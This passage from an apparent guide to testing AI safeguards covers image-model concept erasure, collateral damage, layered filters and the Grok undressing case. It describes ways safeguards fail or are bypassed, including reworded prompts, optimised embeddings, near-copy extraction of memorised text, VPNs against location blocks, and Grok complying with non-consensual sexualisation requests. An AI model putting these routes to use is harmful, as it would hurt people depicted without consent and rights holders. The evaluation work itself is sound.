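Real methods sometimes come close to the noise model. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) analyses a competition in which the entry with the best forgetting score pruned 99% of the model's weights. It lost more than any other top entry when the evaluation also counted how well the model still worked. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, erased Barack Obama, Van Gogh's style and Mickey Mouse from the image model FLUX. After they applied ESD, their detectors found none of the three, but ESD's damage score was about six times as high as those of the two other methods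 they tried. In language models, *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) links one of NPO's good forgetting scores to disrupted text generation.

### From near-misses to unrelated requests

Damage is usually worst on requests closely related to the target, so a tester needs several groups of requests that vary in how closely they relate to it. The last row of this table covers legitimate requests that a method may mistakenly treat as the target.

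| Requests | If the target is the studio's character | If the target is sexual imagery |
|---|---|---|
| Near-misses | A different figure in the same red costume | People in swimwear |
| Related concepts | The studio's other characters | Portraits and dancers |
| Unrelated concepts | Landscapes, furniture | Landscapes, furniture |
| Legitimate requests near the target | People dressed as the character | Anatomical drawings, classical sculpture |

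Testers often have to write the closer groups themselves. Chatthee and colleagues tested related celebrities and artists, but for nudity and characters they measured only general damage, because they found no standard set of comparable concepts. Yet erasing nudity can damage a model's responses to ordinary requests. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) reports that models failed to draw "A portrait of a person" after many of the methods were used to erase nudity.

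When a language model refuses a medical question, the refusal is easy to see. An image model usually just draws something else, so labellers have to check whether the picture shows what the user asked for. A request for a breast self-examination diagram fails if the model draws a woman in a coat, however good the picture looks. (Filters can block legitimate requests too, but finding that out requires a test of the whole product.)

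Some requests are blocked because the developer's rule forbids them, so a better method would still block them. A parody of the studio's character normally shows the character, so a service that never draws the character can't allow the parody. An anatomical drawing falls inside the target if the target is "nudity" but not if it is "sexual imagery". The tester should report these cases separately from the method's mistakes, because only the people who wrote the rule can change it.

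For each request, the company in the running example generates one picture with the original model and one with the changed model, using the same starting noise. Labellers then judge whether each picture is acceptable, again without knowing which model produced it. The company has allowed the share of acceptable pictures to fall by at most two percentage points for other cartoon characters. If about 90% of the pictures are acceptable, 1,000 from each model give a margin of error of about 2.6 points on the difference between the models, which is too wide to check that limit. With 10,000 from each, the margin is about 0.8 points.

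As with the near-misses, the requests have to differ from those in the retain set. The retain set also mustn't overlap with the forget set. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) found that MMBench, a set of questions about pictures, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions. With a random split, about half of the questions to be forgotten also appear in the retain set, so the method trains the model to remember what it is meant to forget.

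### What the usual image scores measure

Papers on concept erasure mostly use automatic scores for damage. The Fréchet Inception distance, or FID, compares two sets of pictures, such as those from the original and changed models. A neural network called Inception turns each picture into a list of numbers. The program summarises each set by its average list μ and by a matrix Σ that records how the numbers vary together, then calculates

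FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far apart the two sets' averages are, and the second measures how differently the sets vary. Two identical sets have an FID of zero.

CMMD uses the lists of numbers that CLIP produces and compares pictures in pairs:

CMMD = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b).

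In this formula, a and a′ are pictures from one set, b and b′ are pictures from the other, and k is high when two pictures are similar. If the changed model's pictures resemble the original's as much as they resemble each other, the terms cancel. Chatthee and colleagues prefer CMMD because earlier research found that it agrees better with people's judgements than FID does and gives more stable estimates.

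Both scores describe whole sets of pictures, and neither measures whether a picture matches its prompt. The CLIP score does measure this, but it can still be high when the picture is poor, since a badly drawn dog may still match "a dog" quite well.

Researchers often calculate these scores on captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The average can hide severe damage to a small group of requests. Suppose 50 of 5,000 captions describe cartoon characters, and the CLIP score for those 50 falls from 31 to 21 while the rest stay at 31. The overall average falls only to 30.9.

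Several papers therefore measure related concepts separately. *Beyond Text Prompts* checks whether a model can still draw a camera after a method has erased guns. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tests concepts that look like the target, are usually paired with it in speech, or belong to the same category, and finds visible artefacts in some of them. Chatthee and colleagues conclude that existing methods can preserve general content but still damage concepts closely related to the target, such as Will Smith when the target is Barack Obama.

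Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) tested a case much like the company's in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*. They erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured the FID for other subjects separately. The unmodified model's CLIP score for Snoopy was 28.5.

| Method | Snoopy, CLIP score (lower is better) | Mickey Mouse, FID | SpongeBob, FID | Dog, FID | Legislator, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
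| MACE | 20.8 | 118.0 | 111.9 | 43.3 | 66.0 |
| SPM | 23.9 | 33.1 | 34.7 | 19.6 | 18.3 |
| AdaVD | 20.3 | 5.7 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| CARE | 19.4 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 5.3 |

MACE, which edits the cross-attention layers, suppressed Snoopy about as well as AdaVD but did far more damage to Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob. A test on dogs alone would have made this damage look smaller than it was. Comparing methods within a column is safer than comparing columns, because FID also depends on how varied the pictures of a subject are. CARE is the researchers' own method, and they copied the other methods' results from an earlier paper.

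### The SEE benchmark

The Side Effect Evaluation benchmark (SEE), which Saha and colleagues published in August 2025, tests concepts at many distances from the target. It groups 79 kinds of object from COCO into 11 broader categories, such as vehicles, animals and furniture. Its prompts combine each object with three sizes, three colours and three materials, so those for "car" include "red car", "small red car" and "small red wooden car". Each object has 64 prompts, including its plain name, for a total of 5,056. The researchers generated four pictures per prompt, or 20,224 for each model.

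Erasing a concept should remove everything below it in the hierarchy and leave the rest alone. After a method erases "car", the model shouldn't draw a red car but should still draw a red bus. Saha and colleagues measured how far another concept is from the erased one by the similarity between CLIP's representations of the two phrases and by the number of attributes that differ between them.

The tests covered six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures as detectors. The table shows the results from CLIP. The other detectors gave similar results, as did tests of four of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1.

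| Method | Target and its variants still drawn | Other concepts still drawn | Attribute appears on the other object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

Even UCE, the least damaging method, removed about a quarter of the model's ability to draw other things. The damage was greatest for concepts close to the target. After the methods erased "cup", the share of successful pictures of wine glasses fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%. Yet distant variants of the target often survived. For example, models that no longer drew "a bird" still drew "a red bird". A test of "bird" alone would not show the damage to other concepts or the surviving variants.

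Strange prompts are unlikely to explain these losses, because the unmodified model drew the requested object over 90% of the time. The losses look larger than those in COCO-based scores, but the two kinds of test measure different things. SEE's detectors check only whether an object is present, so they would also accept a malformed object, such as a bus with six wheels on one side.

Saha and colleagues also erased whole categories and then prompted the models for members of those categories. After the methods erased "vehicle", the models still drew cars, buses and other vehicles in 92–95% of cases, compared with 96% before. The rate stayed above 80% for every method in seven of the eleven categories, according to the paper's table (eight, according to its text). In the other four, the rates ranged from 57% to 82%. This failure of suppression, which the paper calls evasion, also affects how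 a tester should read a low damage score, because a method that blocks little more than the word "vehicle" is unlikely to damage much else.

The last column of the table measures how often attributes move to the wrong object. The prompts named a target with an attribute and a second object without one, such as "an image of a large couch and a donut". After the methods erased couches, the share of pictures with a large donut rose from 32% to between 74% and 83%. In another example, a wooden bench disappeared and the bird beside it became wooden. Across all the prompts, leakage rose by 17 to 26 percentage points.

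Size is the weakest evidence of leakage, because if the couch disappears, the donut may fill the picture and look large. Size had the highest leakage rate after erasure, but its rate was already 55% in the unmodified model, and colour leakage rose more under all four methods for which the researchers reported results by attribute. To tell leakage from the effect of the missing couch, a tester could ask the original model for a donut alone and count how often the detector classifies it as large.

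The researchers also found a partial remedy for surviving variants. Erasing "red couch", "large couch" and the other variants one after another suppressed couches better than erasing them all at once. A developer who tries this should measure the damage again, because 63 successive edits could easily do more harm than one.

SEE covers only everyday objects and simple attributes, not people, styles or characters, so the company can reuse its design but not its prompts.

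### Comparing methods at a matched operating point

Most methods have a strength setting, and increasing it usually suppresses more of the unwanted outputs but also does more damage to the rest of the model. *Unlearning That Lasts* reports that a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, lowers accuracy on forgotten material but often breaks the language model. Comparing one method at high strength with another at low strength therefore mostly measures the difference in settings.

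Khan and colleagues tested this with models that answer questions about pictures. They used six unlearning methods at three learning rates to produce 234 unlearned models. In 64 of them, accuracy on retained questions fell below 70%, which they count as collapse. In their main model, training on wrong answers gave the lowest accuracy on forgotten questions at every learning rate, but at the highest rate it also left the model farthest from a retrained one.

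The retrained model got 81% of the forgotten MMBench questions right, presumably because it could work many of them out, so an accuracy near zero was the wrong goal. Among the collapsed models, those with lower accuracy on the forgotten questions were farther from the retrained model, while among the other 170, models with lower accuracy were generally closer to it. It therefore makes sense to discard badly damaged models before ranking the rest by how much they forgot.

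At a matched operating point, methods have to meet the same limit on damage, and usually one on forgetting, before anyone compares them. The tester can vary each method's strength until its damage reaches the agreed level, as *Distance Is Not Enough* does. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, propose a cheaper way that also works after training has finished. They mix the weights from before and after unlearning:

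mixed weights = (1 − α) · original weights + α · unlearned weights.

The mixed model ranges from the original at α = 0 to the fully unlearned model at α = 1. The tester chooses the largest α that keeps a set share of the original performance on other material, then compares how much each mixed model has forgotten. *GRU* (2025) repeats this with shares of 85%, 90% and 95%, which shows whether a ranking depends on the share chosen.

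Before matching, gradient ascent seemed to make models forget more than NPO did in Wang and colleagues' tests, but it also destroyed nearly everything else they had learned. In one test on Llama 2, the original model scored 0.77 on the material to be forgotten, where 1 means the model can complete the text with very little help. After matching, gradient ascent scored 0.70 and NPO 0.11. Wang and colleagues cite such results to argue that NPO is better overall, but their full table is more mixed. Gradient ascent scored lower than NPO in three of six tests with the original wording and in one of six with paraphrases. The matching was also only approximate, as the models in the Llama 2 test scored 0.78 and 0.72 on other material.

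Suppose the company is choosing between two ways of changing its image model, A and B. It requires the character to appear in at most 2% of pictures with the output filter off, because a filter that blocks 95% of those pictures would then reduce the rate to at most 0.1%. The company tests each method at the strength its developers recommend, then adjusts each method's strength until it does as much damage as the other did at its recommended strength.

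| Method and strength | Pictures showing the studio's character | Acceptable pictures of other characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.0% | 92% |
| A, recommended | 0.4% | 83% |
| B, recommended | 1.2% | 91% |
| A, weakened | 1.7% | 91% |
| B, strengthened | 0.7% | 83% |

At the recommended strengths, the model draws the character a third as often with A as with B, so a suppression score alone would rank A first. But A loses nine percentage points on other characters, and the company allows a loss of only two. When the company weakens A until it does no more damage than B, both methods meet both limits, and B suppresses the character better. With 1,000 pictures per row, the character would appear 12 times with B and 17 times with A, a difference that could easily be chance, so the company uses 10,000.

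Whether A or B is better depends on the damage limit, which the company set in advance. If the company had accepted a loss of nine points, A would be better again, with 0.4% against 0.7%.

### Combined scores and value judgements

Many papers combine suppression and damage into one number. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the harmonic mean of the share of target pictures suppressed, s, and the accuracy on retained concepts, r:

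combined score = 2sr / (s + r).

An ordinary average would give the noise model 50%, for perfect suppression and no retained ability. The harmonic mean is better because it gives that model zero, but it can still hide the swap in the company's example. If s is the share of pictures without the character, A scores 0.91 and B scores 0.95 at their recommended strengths. The original model scores 0.92, higher than A, with no suppression. It draws the character in only 8% of pictures, so its s is already high.

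A natural correction is to measure both parts relative to the original model. A then suppresses 95% of the character's appearances and keeps 90% of the acceptable pictures, while B suppresses 85% and keeps 99%. A now scores 0.93 and B 0.91, so the two formulas give different rankings from the same four measurements. Neither formula shows that A exceeds the company's damage limit or that the ranking changes with strength.

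*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) makes a similar correction for language models and also subtracts the 25% that guessing would score on four-option questions. It then limits each result to between 0 and 1, so a model that avoids the right answer gets the same score as one that guesses, although the first may still hold the information. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* averages each method's ranks on several tests, which discards the size of the differences. A 0.1-point lead on one test can therefore offset a 30-point deficit on another.

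A tester can often narrow the choice without combining the measures into one score. In the SEE results, RECE did better than MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn on all three measures, so those measures give no reason to prefer any of the other four at those settings. The remaining alternative, UCE, let through about 7 percentage points more of the target than RECE but kept about 9 points more of everything else. A plain average of suppression and preservation puts UCE ahead, 68% to 67%, but counting suppression twice puts RECE ahead, 70% to 69%.

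The right weighting depends on what people lose from each kind of failure, so further measurement of these two methods can't determine it. A publisher of medical textbooks might accept some unwanted nudity to keep its anatomical drawings, while the maker of a drawing app for young children might give up such drawings to prevent nudity. Resistance to attack involves a similar tradeoff. In Lu and colleagues' tests, some methods resisted probes but drew unrelated things worse. In Chatthee and colleagues' tests on nudity, an embedding search succeeded 4% of the time against STEREO and 20% against their own method, but STEREO's damage score was 139 and theirs was 1.4.

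Khan and colleagues, who use a combined score themselves, recommend that anyone who ranks methods by a single number state the use they have in mind and show how the ranking changes with the weights. The company's evaluators do this by giving managers the whole table for A and B, including the rows that fail the damage limit. If the managers then decide other characters matter less than they had thought, they can choose A, but they must record that they changed the limit after seeing the results.

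## Testing the deployed product

The comparison of methods A and B covered only the image model, with the output filter off. Customers use a larger product, in which other software handles each request before and after the model generates an image, so the results may not apply to that product.

A chat model may rewrite the prompt before it reaches the image model. If a user types "a cartoon hero in red", the rewriter may add details of the face, build and drawing style, and the longer description may produce the character more often than the user's words would have. The rewriter may also make the request more generic, which would make the product safer than the model alone. Account rules can also affect the results if subscribers, or users in some countries, face fewer restrictions. Image upload can matter even more, because a user can supply a person's face in a photograph even if the model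 learned nothing about that person in training. A company may also offer one model through a website, a phone app and a social network, with different filters on each.

### Layers that miss the same things

To see what each layer contributes, the company runs the same 10,000 requests four times, once for each on/off combination of method B's weight change and the output filter. Suppose it gets these results.

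| Weight change | Output filter | Pictures showing the character |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 8.0% |
| On | Off | 1.2% |
| Off | On | 0.40% |
| On | On | 0.36% |

The filter misses 5% of the original model's pictures of the character. If it also missed 5% of the changed model's, the character would appear in 0.06% of the product's pictures, within the company's limit of 0.1%. But it misses 30% of them, so the product exceeds the limit. This could happen if the pictures of the character that the changed model still produces are mostly unusual ones, such as pencil sketches and back views, which the filter also tends to miss. Testing each layer separately would not have revealed the problem.

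The same applies to two filters. If each misses 10% of the forbidden requests, together they let through 1% if their misses are independent, and 10% if they miss the same requests. In general,

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses.

Two filters' misses are seldom fully independent, because some requests are hard for any filter. Suppose 80% of requests are easy and each filter misses 1% of them, while 20% are hard and each filter misses 46% of them. Each filter then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both filters miss the same request 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.46², or about 4.2%, of the time. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give only 1%.

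To measure the overlap, the tester can have every filter record its decision without stopping the request. This takes many requests, because only those the first filter misses can be used to measure the overlap. Out of 1,000 forbidden requests, the first filter misses about 100. If the second filter misses 42 of those, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate on them is about 32% to 52%.

Extra filters also block more legitimate requests. Two filters that each block 2% of legitimate requests will together block between 2% and 4%, and the total is lower when they block many of the same ones. On a service that receives ten million legitimate requests a week, that is 200,000 to 400,000 wrongly refused.

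A test of an input filter needs both forbidden and legitimate requests. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, explain that lists of forbidden words, which Midjourney used, often fail when users reword their requests. They built a set of about 226,000 prompts based on 723 harmful concepts. Each unsafe prompt has a safe partner, such as "a man gets kissed" for "a man gets murdered". Other versions of the unsafe prompts replace the harmful word with a synonym or with text that a program has optimised to have the same effect on the image model. Because the safe prompts leave out the harmful concept, the tester has to add legitimate requests that include it, such as one for the cover of a murder mystery, to check whether the filter wrongly blocks them.

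Safeguards that act during generation also need to be tested in combination with other safeguards. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the influence of risky words while a diffusion transformer generates an image. On a test of sexual content with FLUX, the method cut the share of risky pictures from 100% to 45.9%, a better result than any of the six methods it was compared with. It would still be weak protection by itself. How much it would add to an output filter depends on whether the filter can recognise the risky pictures that remain.

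### Which Grok did the restrictions cover?

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok's account there to undress people in photographs. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate separately estimated that the account publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

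The companies responded in stages. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) describes the first restriction, a paywall on X. The Shortcut's *Grok will no longer make people wear bikinis when prompted* quotes X's 14 January announcement of two more restrictions. The last row of the table shows what xAI's lawyers later told a Dutch court, as reported in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026).

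| Restriction | Interface | Users | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paywall, by 9 January | Grok on X | People without a subscription | Generating and editing images |
| Editing block, 14 January | The Grok account on X | Everyone, including subscribers | Putting real people in revealing clothing |
| Block by location, promised on 14 January | The Grok account and "Grok in X" | People in places where such images are illegal | Real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing |
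| Safeguards in place from 20 January | Grok generally | Everyone | Non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |

The first three restrictions didn't mention Grok's separate app and website. The editing block didn't cover all of X. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Says It Will Sort of Crack Down* reports that the rules differed between tagging the Grok account and using the Grok tab.

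AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images publicly posted by Grok's X account that showed people in minimal attire fell from about half around the new year to below 10% on 13–14 January. The report updated an earlier analysis, for which the research group collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and used Google's Gemini to classify the people in the pictures, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. X announced the editing block only around 13–14 January, so the paywall or the bad publicity may explain much of the fall. The share also depends on what people ask for, so it doesn't measure how often harmful requests succeeded.

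AI Forensics also reported that Grok's app and website could still produce full nudity and sexual acts. Journalists found similar problems outside the Grok account:

- Guardian reporters uploaded photographs of clothed women to the standalone tool, Grok Imagine, and asked it to put them in bikinis. According to LBC, it made short videos of the women undressing.
- A reporter for The Verge used photographs of himself. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that Grok removed his clothes free of charge in the app, on the website and through the chatbot on X.

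Reuters ran the most systematic of the journalists' tests, reported in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), with details in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain submitted clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and asked Grok for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They told the chatbot that the people pictured hadn't consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts on 14–16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had also warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. On 27–28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 prompts.

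The drop from 82% to 67% could easily be due to chance, even if the prompts in the two batches were equally difficult. The second batch still shows that the chatbot often complied a week after 20 January, the date xAI gives for its safeguards. But the reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so xAI could argue that many of these pictures fell outside its claim about intimate images. The published totals also combine the two countries, so they can't show whether the location-based block worked.

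Only seven of the 24 prompts that failed produced a message calling the request inappropriate. Others produced no reply, a generic error or a picture of somebody else. A tester should retry such requests later, because a temporary fault can look like a working safeguard.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts, which shows that the requests could be blocked. But rivals' results also depend on the requests. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes later tests by WIRED in which Gemini refused one request but eventually drew a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand.

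X and xAI didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions, including whether anything had changed between the two batches. xAI repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies".

Offlimits, a Dutch centre on online sexual abuse, took the companies behind Grok to court in Amsterdam. On 9 March the companies told Offlimits in writing that Grok could no longer produce sexualised material of real people without their consent. That same day, Offlimits uploaded one photograph of a real person and obtained a sexualised video, without any check for consent. Because the companies had claimed that Grok could not do this at all, one video was enough to refute them.

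Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports that xAI also argued in court that it couldn't stop all abuse and shouldn't be penalised for what malicious users do. The court noticed that xAI was claiming both that abuse material was impossible to generate and that a complete guarantee was unachievable. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* supports the second claim, since it describes suppression methods as necessarily imperfect. A company would do better to state a measured rate of unwanted outputs and name the interfaces and requests it applies to.

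On 26 March the Amsterdam District Court ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images of Dutch residents without their explicit consent. The court found that the companies hadn't shown that their measures worked (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). The penalty for disobeying the order is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) has a narrower scope, since the British regulator's case concerns the social network. It was still open, without findings, on 14 October 2026. Ofcom can't investigate how the standalone Grok creates illegal images, because of gaps in the law on chatbots. Its October update nevertheless reports that xAI restricted pictures of real people in revealing clothes on that service in January, and later stopped people with UK internet addresses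 from using its image generator for pornography. The update doesn't describe any tests of these restrictions. A tester would need to try the pornography restriction from a UK address, from abroad, and through a VPN, which can make a British user appear to be elsewhere.

### Exact copies and personal names

Text filters can also block less than users assume. Like the exact-match detectors described earlier, a filter that blocks exact copies can miss a copy with a few changed words, and it may cause those changes itself. When the filter blocks the next word of a memorised passage, the program picks another word, and the model may then resume the passage.

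*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito et al., 2022) describes a filter that prevented all exact copying from the training data, but the model still leaked memorised text in slightly altered form. Small changes to the style of the prompt easily produced such text, and sometimes the original prompt was enough. Ahmed and colleagues later extracted long, nearly exact book passages from commercial models, which suggests that the safeguards on those services also let near-copies through. A tester should therefore ask for the text in capitals, with altered spelling or in another language, and run a near-copy detector on everything the filter passes.

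Filters on personal names tend to block too much. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer", which many people share. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

Even an intended block can do more harm than good. Suppose a private person called Anna Reyes asks a chat service to stop giving out her address. In a month, 1,000 requests contain her name. Twenty ask for her address, and the other 980 concern a novelist with the same name, users' colleagues, or users called Anna Reyes who want help with a job application. Blocking the name stops all 20 harmful requests, but 98% of the blocks are mistakes. The block also doesn't stop requests asking who lives at her address. And if the service stops responding whenever the name appears, someone could prevent it from summarising a document by hiding the name in the text.

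An output filter that blocks the name only when it appears with her street or phone number would avoid most of these mistakes. To compare the two filters, the tester needs both requests about other people with the same name and attempts to get her address without using her name. For public figures, the test should include ordinary questions about their work, since a filter that prevents a false accusation can also block accurate news about the same person.

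### Testing again after release

These results apply only to the version tested. If the company changes only the filter's threshold, it can apply the new threshold to the pictures stored from the last test. If it changes the model's weights or the prompt rewriter, it has to generate new pictures and check its detector again.

The company should also compare the old and new versions request by request. Suppose a new filter catches 12 pictures that the old one missed, but passes 9 that the old one caught. The new filter misses 3 fewer pictures overall, but the company has 9 new failures to investigate.

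After every update, the company reruns all the prompts that have gotten past its safeguards and the legitimate requests that it once wrongly blocked. Because the engineers have already fixed these cases, the company also needs a fresh random sample of ordinary requests and a short search for new failures by people who haven't seen the old ones. If it adds image upload or a new app, it has to test that route from the beginning, with each type of account.

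User reports can reveal wordings and uses that no tester thought of, but they are a poor measure of how often failures occur. Suppose ten million requests produce about 2,000 pictures of the character and users report one in 200 of them; the company then receives ten reports. If it receives twenty the next month, the filter might have got worse, or the report button might be easier to find. People who wanted the picture are also unlikely to report it.

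The company therefore also has people label a random sample of each week's pictures, and a sample of blocked requests to find any that were blocked by mistake. Outsiders can seldom do this, because pictures made privately in an app are visible only to the user and perhaps the company. AI Forensics could count Grok's pictures on X because Grok's account posted them publicly.

Responding to reports quickly isn't enough. X met its targets for how fast it reviews British users' reports of hate and terror content, but Ofcom is still concerned about how effectively X removes illegal material. Ofcom will run its own tests to check X's figures. For images covered by the EU ban, correcting misuse is a legal duty.

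None of these safeguards supports a claim about a model whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. Even the method that Zhang and colleagues built into the drawing process assumes that an attacker can't tamper with it. People who run the model themselves also have no account to suspend and no reason to install updates. A developer that both hosts a model and publishes its weights needs two sets of results, one for the service with every safeguard on and one for the model alone, tested by people who are free to modify it.
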